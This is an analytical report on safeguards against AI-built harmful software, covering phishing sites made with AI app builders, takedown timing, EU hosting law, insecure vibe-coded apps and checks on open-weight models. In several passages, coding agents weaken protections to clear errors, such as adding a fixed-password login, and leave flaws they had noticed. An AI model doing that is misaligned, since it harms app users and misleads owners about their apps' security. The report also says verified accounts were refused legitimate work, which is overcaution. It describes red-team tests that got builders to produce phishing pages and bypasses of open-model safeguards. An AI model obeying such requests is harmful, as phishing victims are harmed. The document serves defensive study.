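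Trend Micro explains that when a captcha page forwards visitors to a phishing site, an automated scanner loading the page finds only the captcha. This makes the page harder for the builder to detect, both when it is generated and when it is published. Asking for a puzzle that forwards people to another address is an ordinary request, and the finished page need not copy anyone's brand. The builder has the conversation, the code and the site, but the part that steals passwords may be on another company's servers. A scan therefore has to follow the link and judge where it leads, and repeat this after publication because the destination can change.

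Guardio says it scans new Lovable sites for "bridge pages" that conceal illicit activity. It claims its work with Lovable prevents millions of visits to harmful sites, but it doesn't report what share of harmful sites the scans miss.

Other campaigns ran the whole fraud on Lovable. In June 2025, nearly 3,500 emails led to sites that impersonated the delivery company UPS and collected card details and text-message codes. The criminals had used a public Lovable project as a template. At the time, anyone could copy a project made with a free account and change its branding with a single request, so even an honest site could be turned into a fake one. Lovable removed the template after Proofpoint reported it.

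Copying could also help Lovable find fakes. If it records which project each copy came from, it could use one confirmed fake to find all the others. Researchers looking for related browser extensions had to infer these links from similarities in the code.

### What the builders say they do

Lovable began checking requests and running daily scans in July 2025. In August, Andriushchenko reported that Lovable's staff had taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks, in addition to the about 1,000 projects that its filter blocked each day.

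These figures don't give a reliable miss rate. The filter would have blocked about 14,000 projects in two weeks, so 300 missed ones would make the rate about 2%, but the staff could remove only what they found, and both numbers cover every kind of rule-breaking. Proofpoint was also finding tens of thousands of harmful links a month. Many harmful sites therefore stayed online, unless most of those links led to a few sites or Lovable also removed sites automatically and didn't include them in the 300.

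Lovable treats any one-to-one copy of a well-known site as malicious if it uses the real name and logo. Its reviewers therefore don't have to answer the hardest question about the fake bank page, which is whether its maker is a thief or the bank's contractor.

Replit also forbids phishing and malware, and says it enforces its rules by acting on reports. According to its *Strike system FAQ*, Replit can take an app offline and let the owner republish it after fixing the problem. Someone banned from its community can't share apps but can still use its online programming tools. Leaving those tools available is reasonable for someone who broke a rule by accident, but a phisher could use them to build a page to host elsewhere.

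Vercel has also acted on outside reports. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) found that people had used v0 to copy the login pages of several companies, including a customer of Okta, which provides sign-in systems. Vercel restricted access to the pages Okta identified and worked with Okta on ways to report others.

Banning an account may achieve little if the owner can easily open another. Netcraft found that some builders require only an email address to sign up, and that most of the mainstream ones it examined accept free webmail accounts.

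### Tests since the new safeguards

Before the July 2025 changes, Proofpoint's researchers needed only one or two requests to make a working phishing site with Lovable, and none were refused. This is consistent with Lovable's low score in the VibeScamming test in April 2025.

Later evidence suggests the changes didn't solve the problem, though most of it is weak. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* relays a report that abuse continued despite the new protections. But its examples come from Proofpoint, and the campaigns for which Proofpoint gives dates began before August. Particle.news' *AI Site Builder Lovable Still Fuels Phishing and Malware Despite New Safeguards* mentions independent tests in which Lovable still produced fraudulent sites, but gives no numbers.

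Tests of other builders had similar results. In October 2025, Rubín and colleagues reported using free versions of several builders to imitate TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Binance. Most designs took only one request, but none could steal anything. In *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, DeHarty (2026) got v0 to draw a realistic Microsoft login page in a trial that required no account. Netcraft's two test pages did capture passwords.

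These testers don't say how many attempts they made, so we can't calculate a miss rate from their results. The results also show little about publication checks, because Netcraft never published its pages and DeHarty stopped when Vercel asked for an account. A company might reasonably let its model generate a Microsoft login page and then refuse to publish it. A test that ends at generation would count this as a failure, even though no victim could have visited the page.

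### How fast a takedown has to be

In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours and to prioritize active phishing. In 2025, Lovable took down a cluster of hundreds of phishing domains in the same week that Proofpoint reported its findings. Netcraft gives its median takedown time as 33 minutes, but it doesn't say when it starts counting, and the figure isn't specific to AI app builders.

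Whether these times are short enough depends on how quickly people respond to a phishing email. Suppose half of the eventual victims enter their passwords within h hours of the email, half of the rest within the next h hours, and so on. If the page comes down after t hours, the share who have already lost their passwords is

1 − 2^(−t/h).

The table shows the result for three assumed values of h. Twelve hours is the average wait for a daily scan if a page goes online at a random time of day.

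| Half of victims respond within | Removed after 33 minutes | Removed after 12 hours | Removed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 hours | 9% | 88% | 98% |
| 12 hours | 3% | 50% | 75% |

In every row, a takedown after 24 hours comes too late for at least three quarters of the victims. A daily scan does only moderately better, and a criminal could wait for a scan to finish before sending any emails. So for phishing, the scan at publication matters much more than the daily one. Daily scans are more useful against pages that stay in use for weeks or turn harmful later.

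Removing one page also doesn't stop its maker from publishing another. DeHarty notes that criminals can easily redeploy a campaign on Vercel, and KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) argues that takedown procedures designed for unchanging sites work poorly against this. If each page lasted 33 minutes and its replacement appeared ten minutes later, a page would be online 77% of the time. But links in emails already sent would lead to the dead page, so the phisher would have to send new emails or have linked to a forwarding page they control.

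### What EU law asks of a host

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* sets rules for companies that host other people's content for users in the EU. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for a customer's illegal content if it doesn't know about it, or if it acts "expeditiously" once it does. For damages claims, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowing. The law doesn't define "expeditiously" in hours, so Lovable chose the 24 hours it promises.

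Article 16 requires every host to offer an easy way to report illegal content electronically. A report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address. If a careful host could recognize the illegality from the report without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about the illegal content and must act quickly to keep its protection under Article 6. A bank's report of a copy of its own login page would normally meet this standard. The host must also tell the bank what it decided. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, says in *EU Notices of Illegal Content* that its staff carefully review every report before making a decision.

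Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what customers store or to search for illegal activity. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it searches voluntarily and in good faith. Lovable's scans therefore go beyond the Act's general requirements, and a competitor that only responded to reports could comply with these articles. A phishing page on the competitor's service could stay up until someone reported it, and most of the damage might be done by then.

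The Act is less clear about software that the host's own model wrote. Article 6 protects a host only for information that a customer provides. The preamble excludes content from the host itself, and hosts whose active role gives them knowledge of or control over the content. A builder could argue that the customer described the page and chose to publish it. A victim could reply that the company's model wrote every line. If courts accepted the victim's argument, builders would have a strong financial reason to refuse more requests, including some honest ones.

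The Act may also produce better figures. Article 15 requires all but small companies to report each year the number of notices they received, their median time to act, and indicators of the accuracy of their automated checks. The European Commission says the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026. Such a report from an AI app builder would be more informative than a promise to act within 24 hours.

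### One company, until the code leaves

A company that runs both checks can leave part of the decision until the app is published. If it can't tell whether a request for a bank login page comes from the bank's contractor or a thief, it could build a draft but refuse to publish it anywhere except on the bank's own domain, which a thief normally can't use. The contractor could then finish the job, while a thief would have a page that nobody could visit. A chatbot that doesn't host anything must either refuse the contractor or risk helping the thief.

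The company can also use what it learns at one stage to improve the other. After refusing a request, it can scan the account's next site more carefully, and after confirming that a page is phishing, it can search the conversation that produced the page for signs that the filter missed. Outsiders can't easily do this because, as *PhiShark2026* (2026) explains, ownership and network records for a page on a shared host often describe the host, not the person who made the page.

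These advantages largely disappear when the maker takes the code elsewhere. Rubín and colleagues note that users can often download a design and have another model add the missing functions. The new host then has the finished page but not the conversation, and the first company never receives that page. The same may be true of the 13 phishing pages on Hugging Face that Aikido didn't attribute to DeepSite.

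In the earlier example, two independent checks that missed 40% and 10% of harmful projects let 4% through between them. If 30% of the makers who got past the first check moved to a host that doesn't scan, the share would rise to

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 14.8%.

Paying Lovable customers can use their own domain while Lovable continues to host the site, so the company can still scan it and take it down. But outsiders lose an important clue. Netcraft says that without the builder's name in the address, an AI-generated site can look like any other. If the site moves to another host, the builder can ban the customer's account but can't remove the page. It could still help the new host by sharing what it knows about the project, if it could recognize its own code after someone had changed it.

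## Security flaws in well-meant AI-built apps

Refusing requests does little to prevent accidental security flaws, because the requests that lead to them are usually innocent. Deng and colleagues confirmed 1,186 flaws in 200 live vibe-coded apps and traced only nine to an instruction that was itself unsafe. They could identify such instructions only where the project files preserved them, so the true number may be higher. The most common cause, accounting for 55.5% of the flaws, was that the user hadn't mentioned a security rule the app needed.

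Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw. In 64% of them, people could see or do things that only others should have been able to, a flaw called broken access control.

### What each check would have to notice

The freelancer who wants an expense tracker might ask for an app where users can sign in and see their spending by month. The request doesn't say that users mustn't see each other's expenses, because that seems too obvious to mention. The model has to infer this requirement and write a rule that lets only the person who entered an expense read or change it. If the model leaves the rule out, a generation check would have to detect that it is missing from the code.

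Several mistakes could expose the expenses, and some are harder than others for a scan to find at publication. Lovable's automatic scan looks for tables with no row-level security. A scan can't judge a rule that lets every signed-in user read every row without information about the table's purpose, because the same rule would be fine for a team's shared shopping list. Even if the table's rules are correct, a server function could return any expense without checking who requested it. Lovable's optional deeper scan looks for this by comparing the server code with the database's ownership rules.

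The flaw may also appear later, for example when the freelancer asks for a button that exports expenses and the agent doesn't apply the rule to the new code. Deng and colleagues attribute 9.3% of flaws to protections that an agent added in one place but not in others. Another 8.4% arose when an agent weakened a protection to get rid of an error. In one app, the agent worked around a sign-in problem by adding a login with a fixed password.

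### Code that works but isn't secure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents make such mistakes. They started with open-source Python projects whose programmers had fixed a security flaw. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the affected feature, and had an AI agent write a request that described only what the feature should do. Other agents then rebuilt the feature. Separate tests checked whether it worked and whether it was secure against the original flaw.

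The current version of the study tests 12 combinations of model and agent software on 186 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, completing 57.0% of the tasks. Its solutions were both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of the working ones were vulnerable. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the same combination scored 61% and 10.5%.

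Zhao and colleagues say in summary that more than 70% of working solutions had exploitable flaws. Their results imply that the share exceeded 70% for nine of the 12 combinations and ranged from 59% to 86% across all of them.

In one task, an agent wrote a password check that worked but answered faster in some cases than in others. An attacker could use the timing difference to find out which usernames exist, but someone testing the app would be unlikely to notice it.

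These percentages don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, or that 79% of all working AI-written features are vulnerable. The tasks were all features that human programmers had originally got wrong, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. However, the security tests target known flaws, so a solution that passed could still have others.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

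Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, has repeated the experiment with newer models. The GPT-5.5 result below is from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the last three rows are from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

| Agent software and model | Worked | Worked and was secure | Worked but was vulnerable | Vulnerable share of working code |
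|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 50% | 57% |

The share of working code that is vulnerable has fallen from 79% to 57%. But newer models also get many more features to work, so the share of all tasks that ended in working but vulnerable code rose slightly, from 45% to 50%. Someone who publishes whatever works would be about as likely to publish a flaw as before.

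Part of the improvement may come from memory. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, found that models sometimes reproduced a project's published fix, including long comments copied word for word. After Endor Labs corrected for this and other problems, the share of secure results for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. A model can't rely on this kind of memory when it builds a new expense tracker.

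A larger test gave similar results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, ranging from a single function to a large part of a program. The agents completed 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for only 25.1%. In this test, memory sometimes made the code less secure, because models reproduced the original code along with its flaw. Fable 5 also failed some attempts because Anthropic's safety system wrongly rejected the work.

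The agents did best at avoiding errors in how a program uses memory, where 34% of attempts were working and secure. For access control, 18% were. Where the code had to withhold sensitive information, only one attempt in 144 succeeded. The expense tracker's flaw is closest to these last two kinds. Careful programmers check memory limits in any program, but the rules for who may see an expense depend on what the app is for.

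### Private data that anyone could find

In May 2026, the Israeli security company Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Replit, Netlify and Base44, an AI app builder owned by Wix, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. These services host apps under their own domains by default, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms (PPC Land, 2026, describing WIRED's report on the survey). The searches would have missed apps on customers' own domains.

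News reports of the results differ. Axios reported that about 5,000 of the 380,000 assets (about 1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED reported that more than 5,000 apps had virtually no security, and that nearly 2,000 of those (about 0.5% of the 380,000) seemed to expose private data.

The exposed material included summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, records from a long-term care facility for children, financial information from a Brazilian bank, and a retailer's chatbot logs with customers' names and contact details. It also included a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, with their dinner reservations. A few apps would have let a visitor become an administrator and remove the other administrators. Red Access also found phishing sites on Lovable's domain that impersonated Bank of America, Costco, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's.

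Replit, Lovable and Wix replied that users decide how to configure their apps. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it is "expected behavior" that people can reach public apps and that users can change the setting with one click. Lovable and Wix complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Wix added that anyone could easily fabricate an app that seems to contain real data. Netlify didn't respond.

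Axios verified several of the exposures itself. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps and that they confirmed data had been exposed. But WIRED couldn't be sure that the data it saw was genuine, so the figure of 2,000 is uncertain.

The companies are right that a public app isn't necessarily a mistake. A shop has to be public, for example, but its customers' orders should be private. The published accounts don't distinguish owners who had the wrong visibility setting from owners whose apps lacked a permission check. The researchers also said some of the tools made apps public by default. If so, many owners may never have made the choice the companies attribute to them.

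The survey's 1.3% is compatible with the 91% that Deng and colleagues found. Red Access looked for data that any visitor could read, while Deng and colleagues examined the source code and counted every kind of flaw.

### Asking for secure code

Zhao and colleagues had already given their agents a general reminder about security, so they also tried more specific help. In one version, the agent first listed the kinds of flaw it considered likely. In another, the researchers told it which kind to avoid. Wu and colleagues, whose original requests never mentioned security, added one sentence asking for functional code without vulnerabilities.

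| Model | Added help | Worked | Worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Agent lists likely flaws | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Agent is told the kind of flaw | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sentence reminder | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | One-sentence reminder | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | One-sentence reminder | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
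| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One-sentence reminder | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

With the extra help, Claude 4 Sonnet lost up to seven points on working features and gained about three on security. Three of the four newer models gained 16 to 22 points with almost no loss of function, so they could evidently avoid many flaws that they otherwise left in. Even with the reminder, more than half of their solutions were broken, insecure or both, and the reminder barely helped with deciding what information to withhold.

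Deng and colleagues tested similar instructions on 70 flaws from real apps. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions.

With a short, ordinary request, the flaw reappeared in 25.7% of runs. Also asking for production-ready code reduced this to 11.0%, and giving the agent security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its changes (23.8%) or using a stronger model (26.2%) made little difference. A detailed technical request raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details literally and used less judgement. The experiment counted only flaws, so the safer versions may have had drawbacks it didn't measure, such as broken features.

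Even the best of these instructions would leave most apps with a flaw. The median vulnerable app in the study had six flaws. If asking for production-ready code removed each flaw independently at the measured rate, more than 95% of apps with six flaws would still have at least one.

The agents also left in flaws they had noticed. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk, but it often just added a warning or a comment. An AI app builder could stop and fix the problem whenever the agent acknowledges a risk. It could also add security instructions to every request, so the freelancer wouldn't have to know what to ask for.

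### Safer defaults

Defaults protect people who don't ask for security. Supabase, a database service that some vibe-coded apps use, describes a new default in *Breaking Change* (2026). Previously, a new table was reachable over the internet as soon as it existed, and only row-level security kept strangers from reading it. Since 30 May 2026, new tables in new projects have by default been unreachable this way until someone explicitly grants access. Supabase explains that the old default dates from a time when a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security.

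With the new default, an expense tracker whose table lacks access rules won't work, so the freelancer will notice the problem. But the error message includes a command that grants access without turning on row-level security. An agent that runs it just to clear the error could leave the expenses open to everyone again. Supabase could measure how often this happens by comparing projects created shortly before and after the change.

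App builders could also keep new apps private until the owner chooses to make them public. Publishing would take the owner of a shop one click, and the default would prevent exposures that happen only because nobody changed the setting. It wouldn't protect the expense tracker once the freelancer opened it to other users.

### Scans before publishing

Lovable and Replit explain what their automatic scans look for but not how many flaws the scans miss or how many of their warnings are wrong. The audit by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of what a thorough scan could achieve. AI auditors listed 2,125 possible flaws in the 200 apps. Another agent then tried to confirm each one, partly by sending harmless test requests to the live app, and kept 1,287. Human reviewers confirmed 1,186 of those.

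Unconfirmed flaws made up 44% of the first list and 8% of the flaws left after the agent had tested them. But the audit used about 39 minutes of computing time per app, compared with seconds for Lovable's quick scan.

AI auditors without such a step can be much less accurate. DZone describes a test of two agents with 2025 models on 11 large Python web apps. Only 14% of Claude Code's warnings and 18% of Codex's were correct. Results can also depend on how the code is written. Pixee's *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should* reports that AI scans in a Replit study caught a flaw in one form but missed it in another. Both Pixee and Replit sell alternatives to scanning with AI alone.

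False warnings are a particular problem for people who can't read code, because they can't tell which ones to ignore. Lovable's scanner records which findings a user dismisses, and the company says this reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its own tests. But if the freelancer dismisses a real flaw as a nuisance, the scanner may stop reporting it.

Lovable can also fix some findings automatically if the user turns this on. It limits these fixes to simple, low-risk changes to avoid breaking features. The agent makes them while the user continues building, so a freelancer who clicks "Publish anyway" and never returns to the project would keep the flaw.

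Paying a person to check the code costs far more than generating it. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions in Endor Labs' test for $672, but only 67 were secure. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour. A different model could do some of this work more cheaply, since models make different mistakes. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents produced working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. Choosing among their solutions could reach at most 44%, and only if the reviewer could always tell which solution was secure.

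### What store review can add

Store review isn't designed to find most of these flaws, and most vibe-coded projects don't go through it because they are web apps. Stores have also approved a vulnerable test app and left vulnerable extensions listed for years.

A store could catch some access-control flaws without seeing the source code. It could require two demo accounts, enter data in one, and have an automated tool try to read that data from the other. An AI app builder could run this test more easily before publishing, because it can create the accounts itself and already has the code and the database structure. Lovable offers something similar through the security company Aikido, whose AI agents attack the running app to test its sign-in and permissions. But the test is optional and Aikido charges for it, so a freelancer who just wants to track expenses is unlikely to buy it.

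## Routes around both checks, and checks on the person

Generation checks apply only to people who use a model that its developer controls, and publication checks apply only to people who use a store or host that reviews software. The share of harmful software that gets checked at all matters as much as the checks' miss rates, but nobody has measured that share for AI-built software. The available figures show how easily people can avoid each check.

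### How long closed models stay ahead

If ChatGPT or Claude refuses a request, the user can turn to an open-weight model. Open models are already good enough to make a fake bank page, since even the small uncensored ones in PhishGen produced some working pages. For harder tasks, how well this works depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index of AI ability and found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out.

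Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and tested K3.1 Pro for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In October, the research group Epoch AI published its own estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

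| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with a closed model from June |

If these lags persist, a closed model's refusal to do the most advanced hacking delays attackers who have no other help by roughly half a year. That may be long enough to fix some of the flaws they would have exploited. If open models can already write the software an attacker wants, a refusal mainly means the attacker has to switch to one of them.

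Switching can save money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at the developers' advertised prices.

People can download the largest open models, but most don't have enough memory to run them. K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than 90 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Most people would have to rent a server or use a company that runs the model for them, and that company could screen requests. But no single company controls access to the model, so an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen them.

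### Removing hacking material before release

Once people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer can't ban them or screen their requests. The developer can train the model to refuse, but AISI says that people with the weights can often undo this easily. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

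Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit what K3.1 Pro could do by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the uncut data, using its own test of how well they exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
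| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably general skill at reading code, planning and using tools, which Moonshot had no reason to remove. AISI's test on three simulated networks supports this, since the released model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

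One developer's restraint also achieves less when its competitors don't do the same. Without the cuts, an attacker could have downloaded a model that solved 90.5% of these tasks. With them, the attacker can use DeepSeek's model and solve 85.7%. The best score available to attackers therefore fell by about five points, half as much as the score of Moonshot's own model.

Restoring missing skills is harder than removing a refusal, because someone has to train the model again. But anyone with enough computing power could train the public weights further, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. The cuts therefore mainly hinder people who lack the money or expertise to retrain the model.

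They also affect defenders, who look for the same flaws in order to fix them. And they don't prevent fake bank pages, which require only ordinary web design. A developer couldn't make a model bad at building login pages without making it bad at building websites.

### Apps from outside the stores

Most of the evidence about software that avoids store review comes from phones. In 2025 Google's Play Protect scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. A separate protection blocked 266 million risky installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps, or about 305 attempts per app. It blocks apps that come from sources such as browsers or messaging apps and request a permission that fraudsters often abuse. Legitimate apps can also request such a permission, so some of the 266 million attempts may not have involved malware.

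Apple reported in May 2026 that in one month it had blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the alternative marketplaces it approves. The figure isn't a count of malware, because pirate stores also carry stolen copies of legitimate apps, and one person may try many times to open the same app.

Counting installations is a better guide to how many people are at risk than counting apps, because criminals can produce thousands of slightly different copies of one program, most of which hardly anyone installs. Google's totals also mix harmful apps with others, since many of the 1.75 million rule-breaking apps it blocked from Play in 2025 were not malicious. For both reasons, the totals are a poor basis for calculating coverage. They would imply that only about 6% of harmful apps had gone through Play's review, assuming that the 1.75 million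 and the 27 million were all the harmful apps in existence.

Neither company's figures include websites, which make up most AI-built software. About 7% of the phishing attacks recorded between May and July 2026 used a host that gives customers addresses under its own domain. Even if these hosts had scanned every page perfectly, they would have caught only those attacks and any others they hosted under customers' own domains.

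### A store's rate and its share

In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021) counted installations by source, using a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. They classed an app as unwanted if it was malware or a less harmful nuisance, such as aggressive adware. Between 10% and 24% of devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

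The first two rows of percentages in the table are theirs, and the rest follows by subtraction. The last column assumes that 10 in every 1,000 installations are unwanted overall.

| Source | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Unwanted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 67% | 8 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | About 10% | 18 |
| Everything else | About 7% | About 23% | 32 |

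An installation from another app store was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. But Play was the source of two thirds of all unwanted installations, because people install so many apps from it. Halving the share of Play installations that were unwanted would have prevented about a third of all unwanted installations, while removing every unwanted app from all the other stores would have prevented only about a tenth.

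The remaining sources of unwanted installations include apps that come with the phone, which accounted for 6%, and backups that carry unwanted apps over to a new phone. Direct downloads from the web were rare but riskier than alternative stores.

The data predate AI-built apps and come from one security company's customers, who may be more careful than other people. The shares would also be very different in countries where Google Play isn't available.

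A lower rate of harmful apps among those published doesn't prove that a store reviews apps better. Suppose two stores each receive 1,000 apps, and criminals submit 10 harmful ones to the first store and 100 to the second. Both stores miss 20% of the harmful apps and approve all the harmless ones. The first store publishes 2 harmful apps out of 992 (0.2%) and the second publishes 20 out of 920 (2.2%). The second store's rate is about 11 times as high, although its check is just as good.

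Criminals might avoid the first store because it charges a fee, asks for identification or has a reputation for strict review. Its customers benefit in any case, but the public as a whole may not if the criminals publish elsewhere. Submitting the same harmless test apps to both stores would show which one has the better check, but not how many criminals each store deters.

### Names behind Android apps

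In August 2025 Google announced that phones with its certified version of Android would eventually accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity, even if the apps came from other stores or websites. It planned to open verification to all developers in 2026 and enforce the rule from September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries following from 2027. On that schedule, most Android phones would still accept apps from unverified developers in December 2026.

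The main benefit of verifying developers is that bans become harder to escape. Google argues that verification stops criminals from using anonymity to cause harm repeatedly. The company could block everything a banned developer had released, even on sites it doesn't control. Google also said it had found more than 50 times as much malware from internet sources as on Google Play. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kotzias and colleagues, because their count includes nuisance apps as well as malware and is six years older.

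Verifying a developer's identity does not check the code. The freelancer who built the expense tracker would pass easily, even if the app's database were still open to everyone. A criminal may also pass by using a stolen or borrowed identity. If a borrowed identity costs $100 and a fake app earns $2,000 before Google blocks its developer, the criminal still makes a good profit.

Screening developers when they sign up seems to stop only some fraud. In 2025, Apple refused 138,000 developer enrolments but also terminated 193,000 accounts over fraud concerns. Some of those accounts were probably years old, so we can't use these figures to calculate what share of fraudulent sign-ups the screening missed.

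F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, said in September 2025 that Google's rule would end the project as it exists. F-Droid usually builds the apps itself from public source code. It argued that it can't make the apps' developers register with Google, and that registering the apps in its own name would take control of distribution away from those developers. It also pointed out that anyone can inspect open-source code, while Google Play has hosted malware from registered developers.

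Independent developers have objected to giving Google identity documents to distribute software outside its store. Developers who make apps for dissidents could be in danger if their names are on record. The rule also gives Google power over competing stores, since the company could stop a developer from reaching most Android users anywhere.

Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can get an account without full verification, but they can distribute their apps to only a limited number of devices. In November 2025 Google also promised to let experienced users install unverified apps after accepting the risk. This would help F-Droid's users, but scammers already phone victims and talk them through switching off protections, which is why Google now prevents people from disabling Play Protect during a call. The new option would need similar safeguards.

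Google already verifies developers on Play, and its yearly reports offer some evidence about where banned people go.

| Year | Developer accounts banned from Play | New malicious apps found outside Play |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 333,000 | 5 million |
| 2024 | 158,000 | 13 million |
| 2025 | 80,000 | 27 million |

One would expect this if criminals were leaving Play for places that don't check identities. But Google introduced the real-time scanning behind the last column only in late 2023 and then expanded it, so it would have found more malware even if nobody had moved. Criminals may also have used AI to make more versions of the same programs.

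Because the new rule is being introduced in stages, researchers could get better evidence by comparing infections in the first four countries with infections in similar countries where the rule doesn't yet apply. They should also count phishing sites, because Android's rule doesn't cover websites, so criminals blocked from distributing fake banking apps can still put up fake bank pages.

### Fuller access for vetted security workers

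AI companies can also vet the person making a request instead of judging only the request. Vetting can reveal whether a security tester or a thief is asking for the code, which the code itself doesn't show. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers describe this access as a head start, but by late September they considered GLM-5.3 similarly capable. The defenders therefore had about five months at most before attackers could download a comparable model.

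The number of vulnerabilities found somewhat overstates the benefit, because finding one protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update. GLM-5.3 can also exploit the delay between the fix and the installation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also points out that researchers could have found many of the counted vulnerabilities without restricted models.

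Checks on the person mainly disadvantage people who don't get access. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai benefits commercially from this argument, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may well need such a tool more than a large company with its own security staff does. Access may not be enough either, since Claude models often refused requests from verified accounts in MobileCybench.

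Z.ai used vetting only temporarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks. Everyone then got the model, including small teams, but the delay left far less time for repairs than Glasswing's five months.

Vetting also gives thieves more reason to steal the access keys of approved accounts. A company could reduce this risk by limiting each account to systems that the customer has shown it owns or has permission to test. That would also address misuse by vetted testers, though it would slow down honest work.

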